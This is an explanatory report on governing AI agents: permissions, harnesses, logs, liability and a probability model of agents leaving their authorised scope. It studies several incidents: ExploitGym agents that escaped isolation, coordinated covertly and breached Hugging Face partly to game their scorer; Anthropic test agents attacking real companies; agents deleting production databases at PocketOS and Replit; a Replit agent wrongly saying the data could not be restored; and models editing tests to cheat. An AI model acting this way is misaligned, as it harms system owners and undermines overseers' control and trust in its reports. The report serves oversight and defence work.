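# AI agents in government and company systems: permissions, audits, liability and shutdown

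## AI agents, their scope and the parties responsible

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools so it can take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. For example, a chatbot can explain how to chase a late invoice, while an agent can open the accounting system, find the invoice and send the reminder. Companies and public bodies now run agents inside systems that hold customer records, payments and program code, and some agents have done things there that nobody authorised.

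Organisations and lawmakers have five main ways to deal with this. Limits restrict an agent to the systems and actions its work requires. Logs, the stored records of an agent's inputs, actions and results, let people reconstruct what it did. Audits check an agent, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, so that others need not rely on the organisation's own claims. Liability rules determine who pays for the harm. A kill switch is any means of halting an agent or model immediately, from revoking one password to withdrawing a model from all users.

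*Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) points out that there is no agreed definition of AI agents. Part of the difficulty is that systems vary in how independently they act. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with four ways of scheduling a meeting. At the first level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for a person to approve. At the third, it books the meeting from a one-line instruction and tells the user afterwards. At the fourth, it also watches the participants' calendars and can rearrange the meeting by itself. Most of the difficulties begin at the third level, where the software makes changes before anyone has reviewed them.

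### One task, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an electricity company that the house number on her account is wrong, and a clerk forwards the email to an agent with the instruction to correct it. The agent's model only produces text and cannot access the customer database directly. Software called the harness connects the model to files, accounts and tools and carries out its actions. The harness sends the model the clerk's instruction, the email and a description of the available tools. The model returns a request in a fixed format to look up the account number, but no lookup happens until the harness carries out the request.

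The harness then checks the request against any rules the company has set and passes it to the database with a credential (a password, key or token that lets software use an account or service). The database accepts the credential and returns the record, which the harness passes to the model. The model then produces its next request, to change 14 to 41. The harness carries out that request too and returns the confirmation to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs either a report that the task is done or a request for a person's help.

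Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the same loop with travel expenses. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent has no information about the limit, so it may stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, a file nobody had listed as part of the job. In practice, an agent differs from an ordinary script, whose author fixes the steps in advance, because the systems the agent will try to reach depend partly on what it finds along the way.

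Writers use "harness" in narrower and wider senses. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails the model works under, and counts the tools separately. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses it for the whole layer that turns model output into action. Liu distinguishes this layer from the environment (the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on) and from the platform through which a vendor delivers the agent. The wider sense suits questions of responsibility better because it includes credential handling and approval gates, where an action waits until a person allows it. Liu also argues that evaluators should test the model and harness as a pair, and cites a benchmark in which the results differed when the harness changed but the tasks stayed the same. If Liu is right, a good safety score for a model alone is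 fairly weak evidence that the same model is safe with write access to a customer database.

### Instruction, access and approval

Even in this routine task, what the agent was told to do, what its credential lets it do and what its owner would have approved are three different things. Suppose the agent finds two records for the customer, one of them years old. The clerk asked only for a corrected address. The IT department issued a credential for the entire customer table because that was quicker, so the agent can edit or delete any record in it. If asked, the agent's owner, the head of customer service, would have let it correct both records but not delete the old one, which contains the payment history for an open dispute.

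Scope is the set of actions and systems that the people responsible for an agent have authorised. Anything the agent does outside that set is out of scope, whatever its reason. Deleting the old record is out of scope, even though the database permitted it and removing duplicates looks like good housekeeping. Scope can also include actions the instruction doesn't mention. A request to correct an address, for example, plainly carries permission to open the customer's record. Cases like the address on the second record are harder, because the owner would probably have agreed but nobody asked.

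The three also leave different evidence. A log can preserve the instruction, and the system's settings show what the credential allowed. Approval is harder to establish. Unless someone wrote down the approved scope, investigators have to infer it from policies and from what staff in the same job are allowed to do. After an accident, the people they ask also have a stake in the answer.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the stated goals and seven went beyond them. The seven included telephoning the airport, which was not part of the task, and reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Because the researchers wrote the script, the proportion does not estimate how often real agents overreach. Their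 classification is useful because it counts reading data without authorisation as overreach, even when the agent changes nothing and the result might be helpful.

Excessive access is a familiar security problem, and the standard answer is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of Kovant, gives an example in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026). An agent may have permission to query data on travellers' preferences, but when it books one person's trip, it should have access only to that person's data.

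Sometimes nobody knows how much access an agent has. The Canadian guide describes an illustrative case in which designers intended an agent only to draft replies to service requests, but certain reply actions in the ticketing system automatically marked requests as resolved. During a busy period the agent began closing requests, and some clients got incomplete service. Everyone agreed on the agent's scope, and the label "draft only" described it correctly, but the label did not change what the software would do.

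Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. A company may allow an agent to read confidential files and also to send email outside the company. Doing one after the other may leak the files, yet conventional access controls would allow both because they check each request separately. Delegation makes this worse. A person may instruct one agent, which instructs a second, which calls a tool, and many systems check only the last caller. Tallam proposes reducing authority at every handover, so that no agent holds more than the person or agent that delegated to it. This proposal has not yet had a full trial with live agents, but Tallam's account of the problem does not depend on one.

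The best available figure on how common such gaps are is rough. *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (The National, 2026) reports on a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, commissioned by the software company Dataiku. Of those in the United Arab Emirates, 80% said they had seen an agent act against business intent or policy while staying within its technical limits. In the same group, 62% said they had caught the problem before it did harm. Dataiku sells AI management software, and the answers rest on executives' recollection and give no rate per agent or per task. They still suggest that agents commonly have wider access than was approved.

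### What each party can see and control

At least six parties can contribute to what an agent does, and each has a different view of it. The table describes the usual position, which contracts and technical arrangements can change.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: makes the model | Requests to the models it hosts, but not the deployer's internal rules | The model's training; access to the hosted model |
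| Maker of the agent product: supplies the harness | The product's design, and whatever usage data customers share | Available tools, default permissions and approval gates |
| Deployer: puts the agent to work | Its instructions, its policies and the logs it keeps | The task, the credentials it hands over, the supervision |
| System owner: runs the system the agent acts on | Activity reaching the system, and the account behind it | Who may connect, and what each account may do |
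| Cloud provider: rents out computers and storage | Account and machine activity, seldom its purpose | Suspension of accounts and machines; some backup and deletion rules |
| Person harmed | The consequences, often late | Very little beyond a complaint or a lawsuit |

One organisation often fills several of these roles. Anthropic makes a model and agent products that run on it, and the electricity company in the example is both deployer and system owner. If a deployer runs an openly available model on its own computers, the developer has no role in running it and cannot see the requests or cut off access.

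In public bodies, the deployer often depends on outside firms. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the US government's inventory of its AI uses and found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses whose entries gave details of development. Most entries gave none, so the true share could be quite different. The official who answers for an agent may well not have helped build its harness. The Canadian guide makes a designated human owner accountable even when the agent acts by itself within approved permissions. That rule is clear inside a department, but it doesn't settle what the vendor owes the department, or what either owes a citizen who loses a benefit. Mohanty, who interviewed people at AI companies and civil-society groups, lists the division of responsibility among these parties as unsettled.

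The underlying difficulty is that knowledge and control are divided among several parties. The deployer knows what it wanted the agent to do, the developer knows more about how the model tends to behave, and the product's maker may have chosen the default setting that mattered. The person harmed typically has access to none of this information.

### The deployer's own systems and a stranger's

When an agent exceeds its scope inside its deployer's own systems, as when an agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS, the deployer runs the affected system or rents it under contract. The deployer granted the access, can examine the records of both the agent and the system if it kept them, and can cut the agent off, though not necessarily quickly. Only 10% of the executives in Dataiku's survey thought their organisation could reliably identify and contain a problem agent across its systems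 within one to two hours.

A system owner with no relationship to the deployer is in a much worse position. It has agreed to nothing and may see only unfamiliar activity, without knowing whose agent is causing it or whom to contact. It can block the agent's traffic but cannot shut the agent down. The deployer's approval does not cover this activity, because a company cannot authorise actions on someone else's computers.

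In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal security tests on agents that were supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got online and entered computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to share. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, while Hugging Face was the system owner and had no part in the test. OpenAI says that these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the case shows that agents can do this but is poor evidence of how often ordinary office agents would. The problem also reached a public service, in the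 breach of a Medicare statistics portal.

Many everyday arrangements fall between these two cases, such as an agent that orders parts through a supplier's website using the customer's account. The website belongs to an outside company, but that company granted access, and the account's terms help to define the agent's scope.

### How widely organisations use agents

No official source counts the agents in use in 2026, and official surveys mostly measure AI of any kind. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used some AI in June 2026, up from around 12% in late 2023, and that only a tenth of those users described their use as extensive. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when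 larger employers are given more weight.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked about agents when it interviewed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. About 16% used AI, and 7% of those used agents, according to the summary in Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). That is about 1% of businesses, though the figure is old for a field that changes this quickly.

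Surveys of large companies report much higher use of agents. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's compilation, quotes a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 22% at smaller ones. In Dataiku's survey, 9% of chief information officers reported more than 500 agents. These numbers need not contradict the British ones, since most businesses are small and ONS notes that surveys of senior executives tend to produce higher figures for AI use generally.

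Gonzalez, Stoica and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases in depth for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that share has probably fallen.

The US federal inventory is the fullest record of AI use by public bodies. It lists 3,611 uses for 2025, of which 1,818 were deployed or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That article reports growth of 105% in a year, while Brookings reports 69%, because the two start from different totals for 2024. Some of the growth also comes from broader reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to report research uses, with no major change in actual use (*Disclosed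 government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also gives little detail on the kinds of work agents are likely to do. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by OMB, the White House budget office, lets agencies report some common uses collectively unless the use is high-impact. These include writing code, managing help-desk requests, booking travel and running security controls, so an agent doing any of those jobs might never have its own entry. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partners from four other countries issued joint guidance in May, CISA's notice nonetheless described agents as increasingly part of mission-critical systems, though it gave no figures.

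## How agents come to act outside their scope

An agent leaves its scope when it tries something nobody authorised and the systems around it fail to block it. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) built a probability model that distinguishes the attempt from the failure to block it, and used the model to compare published incidents with laboratory tests.

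Suppose the electricity company's agent, sent to correct an address, finds the customer's record locked. It can try again, look for another way into the record, or tell the clerk that it is stuck. Bouke treats any task as a series of attempts, up to some limit. The task ends if the agent finishes within its scope, leaves its scope, or stops safely by reporting that it cannot go on or asking a person for help. Otherwise, the agent makes another attempt. If the system blocks an out-of-scope action, the task continues, and the agent can still leave its scope on a later attempt.

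### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let s be the chance that an agent still at work finishes properly on its next attempt, g the chance that it stops safely, and e the chance that it leaves its scope. Statisticians call these chances hazards. The last of them is a product:

e = a × b

The chance that an agent succeeds in acting outside its scope is e = a × b, where a is the chance that it tries an out-of-scope action and b is the chance that the environment lets that action succeed. Halving either a or b therefore halves e. If an agent tries such an action in one of every ten attempts at a task, and the environment lets a fifth of those actions through, e is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Training and clearer instructions mostly lower a, while isolation and tighter permissions mostly lower b.

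If the hazards stay the same from one attempt to the next, the chance that the agent has left its scope by attempt K is

F(K) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K]

where h is the sum of the hazards that end the task: s + g + e, plus the chance that a monitor halts the agent, if there is a monitor. The term (1 − h)^K is the chance that the task is still running after K attempts. The bracket is therefore the chance that it has ended somehow, and e/h is the share of endings in which the agent left its scope.

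The top two rows below are Bouke's own example. The others apply the formula to an impossible task, where s = 0. None includes a monitor.

| Finish (s) | Stop safely (g) | Leave scope (e) | Attempts allowed | Chance of leaving scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.0915 (0.092 in the paper) |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.446 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | unlimited | 1 |
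| 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | unlimited | 0.2 |

In Bouke's example, the agent is as likely to finish the task as to leave its scope on each attempt. When both chances increase equally, the risk that it leaves its scope within ten attempts rises from about 9% to 45%, because most tasks then end one way or the other before the attempts run out. Comparing two agents by their ratio of successes to violations would miss this difference, since the ratio stays the same.

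If an agent has an impossible task and no way to stop safely, the task can end only when the agent leaves its scope. With unlimited attempts, this is certain to happen eventually, even if the chance is only 2% per attempt. Adding an 8% chance of stopping safely on each attempt lowers the overall risk from 100% to 20%. Over ten attempts, it lowers the risk only from 18% to 13%, so safe stopping matters most for agents that may work for a long time. Limiting the number of attempts also helps, but the limit has to be strict. With a 2% chance of leaving scope per attempt and no safe stopping, keeping the overall risk below 5% means allowing at most two attempts.

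The risk that at least one agent leaves its scope grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of leaving its scope and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Agents that share discoveries are not independent, and Bouke leaves open how much sharing changes the risk.

The formula is more useful for reasoning than for prediction. In practice, the hazards probably change as an agent runs out of ordinary options. Nor is *a* a fixed trait of the AI model, since what an agent tries depends on its tools and on what has already failed. Nobody has measured the full set of hazards. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents and found none that recorded everything the calculation requires.

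### What the published incidents have in common

Bouke also audited incident reports dated from January 2025 to late September 2026. An incident qualified if an agent using tools had caused, or tried to cause, an effect outside the scope its operator had approved, and if the developer, the evaluator, a government body or a regulator had reported it. Twenty-two incidents qualified.

In six of the cases, the agent could not complete its task within its scope. According to thirteen reports, the agent carried on rather than stopping or asking for help, and five reports give no information on whether it stopped. In nineteen cases, an environment meant to be isolated had open internet access.

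The count of six is uncertain. A second coder, who had not seen the original answers, agreed with them on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases. They differed mostly because one coder inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". The figure of nineteen does not measure b, because people write incident reports after an attempt has succeeded and seldom count the attempts that failed.

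Agents sometimes act outside their scope even when they could complete the task properly. Bouke classed three of the incidents this way. Scientific American reports that, in security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), some agents also went beyond their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended.

Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, happened in ordinary deployment. Twelve happened in evaluations (including the Medicare portal breach), six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. The incidents are good evidence of how agents can leave their scope, but one deployment case cannot show how often deployed agents do so or what the usual reasons are. Nor does having only one case show that deployment is safe, because AI developers keep transcripts of their tests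 and some have searched them, whereas a company whose agent damages its own records may never publish a report. Many of the test agents also had orders to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards, so the tests are almost no help in estimating how often an office agent will leave its scope.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest incident in the audit is the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit security flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that kept going for a long time, and messages between agents.

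The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that an internal service for downloading software could also carry messages between them. Flaws in the same service gave some of them a route to the internet. Earlier warnings included notes that agents left for one another in May and an alert on 27 June that led staff to the improvised message board. Staff decided that the test could continue.

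Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems by exploiting weaknesses in the company's software and using credentials that its users had left exposed online. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 were in contact on the message board and about 700 joined the intrusion. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly took part. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was out of scope, so ignorance of the boundary does not explain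 their actions.

The accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into marking impossible tasks as passed. If so, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the incentive.

Training had made such attempts more likely. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no control for setting the time. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model that carried out most of the intrusion.

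Bouke used OpenAI's figures to estimate how much impossible tasks contributed. The 198 never-solved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one of the 700 solved tasks, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

That ratio measures discussion, not break-ins. It also combines two effects, because an agent that cannot finish may be more inclined to cheat on any given attempt, and it keeps making attempts for longer. Participation in the board rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, from roughly zero at the three lowest settings to about 7% at the highest. This is consistent with longer work giving agents more chances to act outside their scope, although more reasoning is not the same as more attempts.

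In a later test, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The measurement is OpenAI's own, but it is a strong reason not to assume that the July behaviour carries over directly to its commercial products.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents from a review of 141,006 runs. After a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, the total was four incidents across seven runs. In each incident, an agent had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The agent was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

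In four runs, agents attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Another agent published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the stop command failed.

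In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the agents had described the real systems as part of a simulation. By September, it had revised that explanation. Its researchers restarted runs partway through and changed the evidence the agent saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, generally continued even when there was stronger evidence that the system was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

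The actions succeeded because the connection was open, and the July account explained little beyond that. The later experiments indicate that the agents were also very likely to attempt such actions. In a simulated re-enactment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far those rates apply to real systems.

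### Experiments that separate trying from succeeding

Unlike incident reports, experiments can hold b fixed while researchers change what the agent knows. Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent did this in *The Missing Boundary* (September 2026). They ran five models through 1,200 simulated tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or handling a software release. The rules on what was off limits stayed visible in half the runs, while in the other half the harness replaced the earlier history with a summary that omitted them. Harnesses commonly summarise long tasks because a model can take in only so much text at once. The researchers also varied whether an unauthorised action would work. There was always a permitted way to reach the goal.

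| | No unauthorised action possible | Unauthorised action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

Each cell shows the share of 300 runs in which the agent went out of scope. The two zeros follow from the design, because b was zero in those runs. The main finding is that, when unauthorised actions worked, the share rose from 9.33% for agents that knew the rules to 55% for agents that didn't. Only knowledge of the rules differed between these two cells. Urgent deadlines had a smaller effect, raising the share from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and an unauthorised action was possible.

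Ying and colleagues then tried ten other kinds of task. Agents went out of scope in 62% of runs without the rules and in none with them. In one task, the agent was allowed to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live service but needed approval to carry out the change. When the summary omitted that condition, the agent went ahead without approval in all 25 runs. There were no violations in the 100 runs that tested a summary that kept the rules, so summarising alone did not cause the violations.

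The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the study does not show how often commercial harnesses lose them. Even when the rules were visible, agents violated them in 28 of 300 runs (9.33%). *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark in which removing an explicit statement of scope also raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0% to 17.1%.

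Whether an agent acts outside its scope also depends on what it can do when it is stuck. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a task for a person and stop. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

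Bouke points out that a higher g may not fully explain the drop for GPT-5, because offering a way out may also have changed how often the agent tried to cheat. The experiment measures cheating on coding tests, which only partly overlaps with leaving scope, and the models are now old. Giving agents a way to report an impossible task still looks worthwhile, since it takes little effort. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks.

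*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, March 2026) tested two openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting payments to get round the limit. Each model was tested with and without a tool for making transfers. Without the tool, Llama's written responses never broke the policy. With it, on requests that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%.

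In Yu and colleagues' description, the 82% comes from runs in which the simulated bank blocked prohibited transfers, and the 41% from separate runs in which it let them through. Bouke treats the two figures as coming from the same runs, which would make b one half, but figures from separate conditions cannot be divided to find b. It is odd that only 41% succeeded when the bank was blocking nothing. Yu and colleagues' explanation, that execution constraints or enforcement stopped the rest, does not fit that condition well. The result does show that a model can refuse a transfer in conversation and attempt it when it has the means.

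Bouke cites a clearer example from another evaluation, in which the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The environment stopped most of the attempts, so counting only harmful outcomes would have made the agent look far better behaved than it was.

### Surveys and incident counts

The claim that about 80% of firms have seen agents exceed their scope rests mainly on surveys by companies that sell software for controlling agents. AIwire's *SailPoint Research Reveals AI Agents as Enterprise Security Blind Spot* (June 2025) reported that 80% of organisations had encountered unintended actions by their agents, including unauthorised access and improper data sharing. SailPoint, an identity-security company, based the figure on a Dimensional Research survey of 353 people with security duties at large companies. But an agent can do something unintended without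 leaving its scope, for example by booking a permitted trip for the wrong day.

GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, cites a similar figure. In a November 2025 survey by Gravitee, which sells agent-management products, 82% of US companies using agents had seen them behave unexpectedly, which included making incorrect decisions. The brief's opening summary applies the figure to US companies in general. The brief discloses in its notes that a vendor commissioned the survey.

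In September and November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance asked 445 IT and security staff more directly about agents exceeding their scope, and more than half reported it. The security vendor Zenity paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

None of these surveys measures how often agents act outside their scope. A company that saw one stray action in a year counts the same as a company that sees one every hour, and a company with hundreds of agents is far more likely to have an incident to report. The true share of companies affected could be higher or lower, partly because those with poor logs may have missed incidents. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many security staff have seen agents misbehave, but not of how likely a given agent is to do so.

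For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched the social network X for posts containing screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. From 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 incidents that scored at least five out of nine on their scale of evidence for "scheming" or related behaviour. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, while the related behaviour could be misaligned without being covert. Because the count includes this related behaviour, and chatbots as well as agents, it does not measure how many agents acted outside their scope.

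Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is less likely to explain the whole increase. The increase could still reflect wider use of agents, or users being more willing to post screenshots when something goes wrong.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* applies a stricter test and lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. The difference between 44 and 698 is probably due largely to what each project counted and where it looked. Neither number can be converted into a rate, because neither project has a figure for how many tasks AI systems carried out over the same period.

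## Permissions, approvals and backups inside a company

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder and Railway, the company's cloud provider, both published accounts. The accounts agree on enough to show which controls failed and which others might have stopped the deletion or limited the damage.

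### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system that customers don't use. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that Railway rents out.

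To do that, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deleting stored data. The agent sent a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. In nine seconds, this deleted the production database and the backups that Crane could see.

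The next day, a Saturday, people turned up to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, then helped his customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) describes 30 hours of chaos, but Crane's "30+ hours" is the time between the deletion and his writing the post. By then his customers were working again with large gaps in their records, and the complete data came back later. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to the Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated Monday 27 April. The recent records were missing for about two days, perhaps slightly more.

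Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane has said much the same. But Crane also says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes a reply. The 30 minutes seems to cover only the repair after the two men were in direct contact. PocketOS was without its data for much longer.

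### Where the two accounts differ

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and writes that the customer has all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery but disagrees with Railway's account of the backups and the token.

According to a line Crane quotes from Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies whether or not a customer sets up backups. He doesn't address the line in the documentation, and it is unclear from Railway's statements which copies its engineers used. Either way, Crane could not find or restore a recent copy without help from Railway's staff.

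Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but that the one in the file covered the whole account. He accepts that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

That corrects only part of Crane's complaint. Abdelwahab's project tokens limit where the holder can act, but Crane also wanted to limit what the holder can do, so that a token for changing domains could not delete a disk. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token for that environment might still have been enough to delete the database.

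According to both accounts, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions that a program requested directly had no such delay. Railway has since extended the delay to those deletions too.

### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though Crane presents it as an admission on the record. The model wrote it from a conversation that already contained the rules, the deletion and a demand for an explanation, and another model given the same transcript could have written much the same apology. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns, and that earlier studies found agents inclined to please the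 user.

Some of the confession can be checked. Crane says the rules it quotes are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules. The agent's claim that it guessed about staging is plausible, and if that is true, the agent misjudged what the command would affect and did not knowingly destroy live data. What the agent wrote before the call would be better evidence on that point, but Crane's post includes none of it.

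### The Replit deletion

An agent's account of its own actions can also be wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

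The harm was smaller than at PocketOS. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work and that he described the app as a demonstration, although the data was real.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could still alter the database as before. SaaStr says Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. PocketOS likewise relied on written rules telling its agent not to run destructive commands. In terms of e = a × b, such rules may make an attempt less likely, but they do nothing to block it.

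Replit had also been using one database for both development and live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the two, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Replit's documentation page *Production Databases* now describes separate databases for live data and for experiments. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

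### Identity, access and expiry

The first control on an agent's action is the identity the agent uses. If each agent has its own account, other systems can tell its requests from a person's. They could not do so at PocketOS, where Abdelwahab says Railway's system treated the deletion like any request from a person's command line or an automated release script.

A separate identity alone would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent used a credential meant for something else. A separate identity helps when the agent cannot reach staff credentials. The system owner can then apply stricter rules to the agent, and someone can revoke its access in an emergency without locking out the staff. But someone has to create, review and close every account, which is a substantial job at a company with hundreds of agents.

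Least privilege would have made the bigger difference. Railway would have refused a deletion request from a token that could only change domains. But the provider has to offer tokens that narrow, and someone at the company has to work out which permissions each task needs. They will sometimes grant too few, and the agent will be blocked halfway through a legitimate job.

Those refusals carry the risk that an agent will look for another way forward, as the PocketOS agent did when a credential did not work. Tighter permissions will produce more refusals, so they work best when the agent cannot read files containing other people's credentials and can easily report that it is stuck.

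A short-lived credential expires soon after the task it was issued for. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS token as long-lived. If it had expired an hour after Crane finished with the domains, it would most likely have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry would not help if the agent misused a credential issued for its current task. Long jobs also need a way to renew access, and agents cannot start new work when the service that issues credentials is down.

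### Checking each call outside the model

A gateway is software outside the model that receives each tool call and checks it against rules before passing it on. It enforces those rules even when the model does not follow the instructions in its prompt. At PocketOS, a simple rule against deleting storage from a staging task would have been enough to stop the deletion, provided the request had to pass through the gateway.

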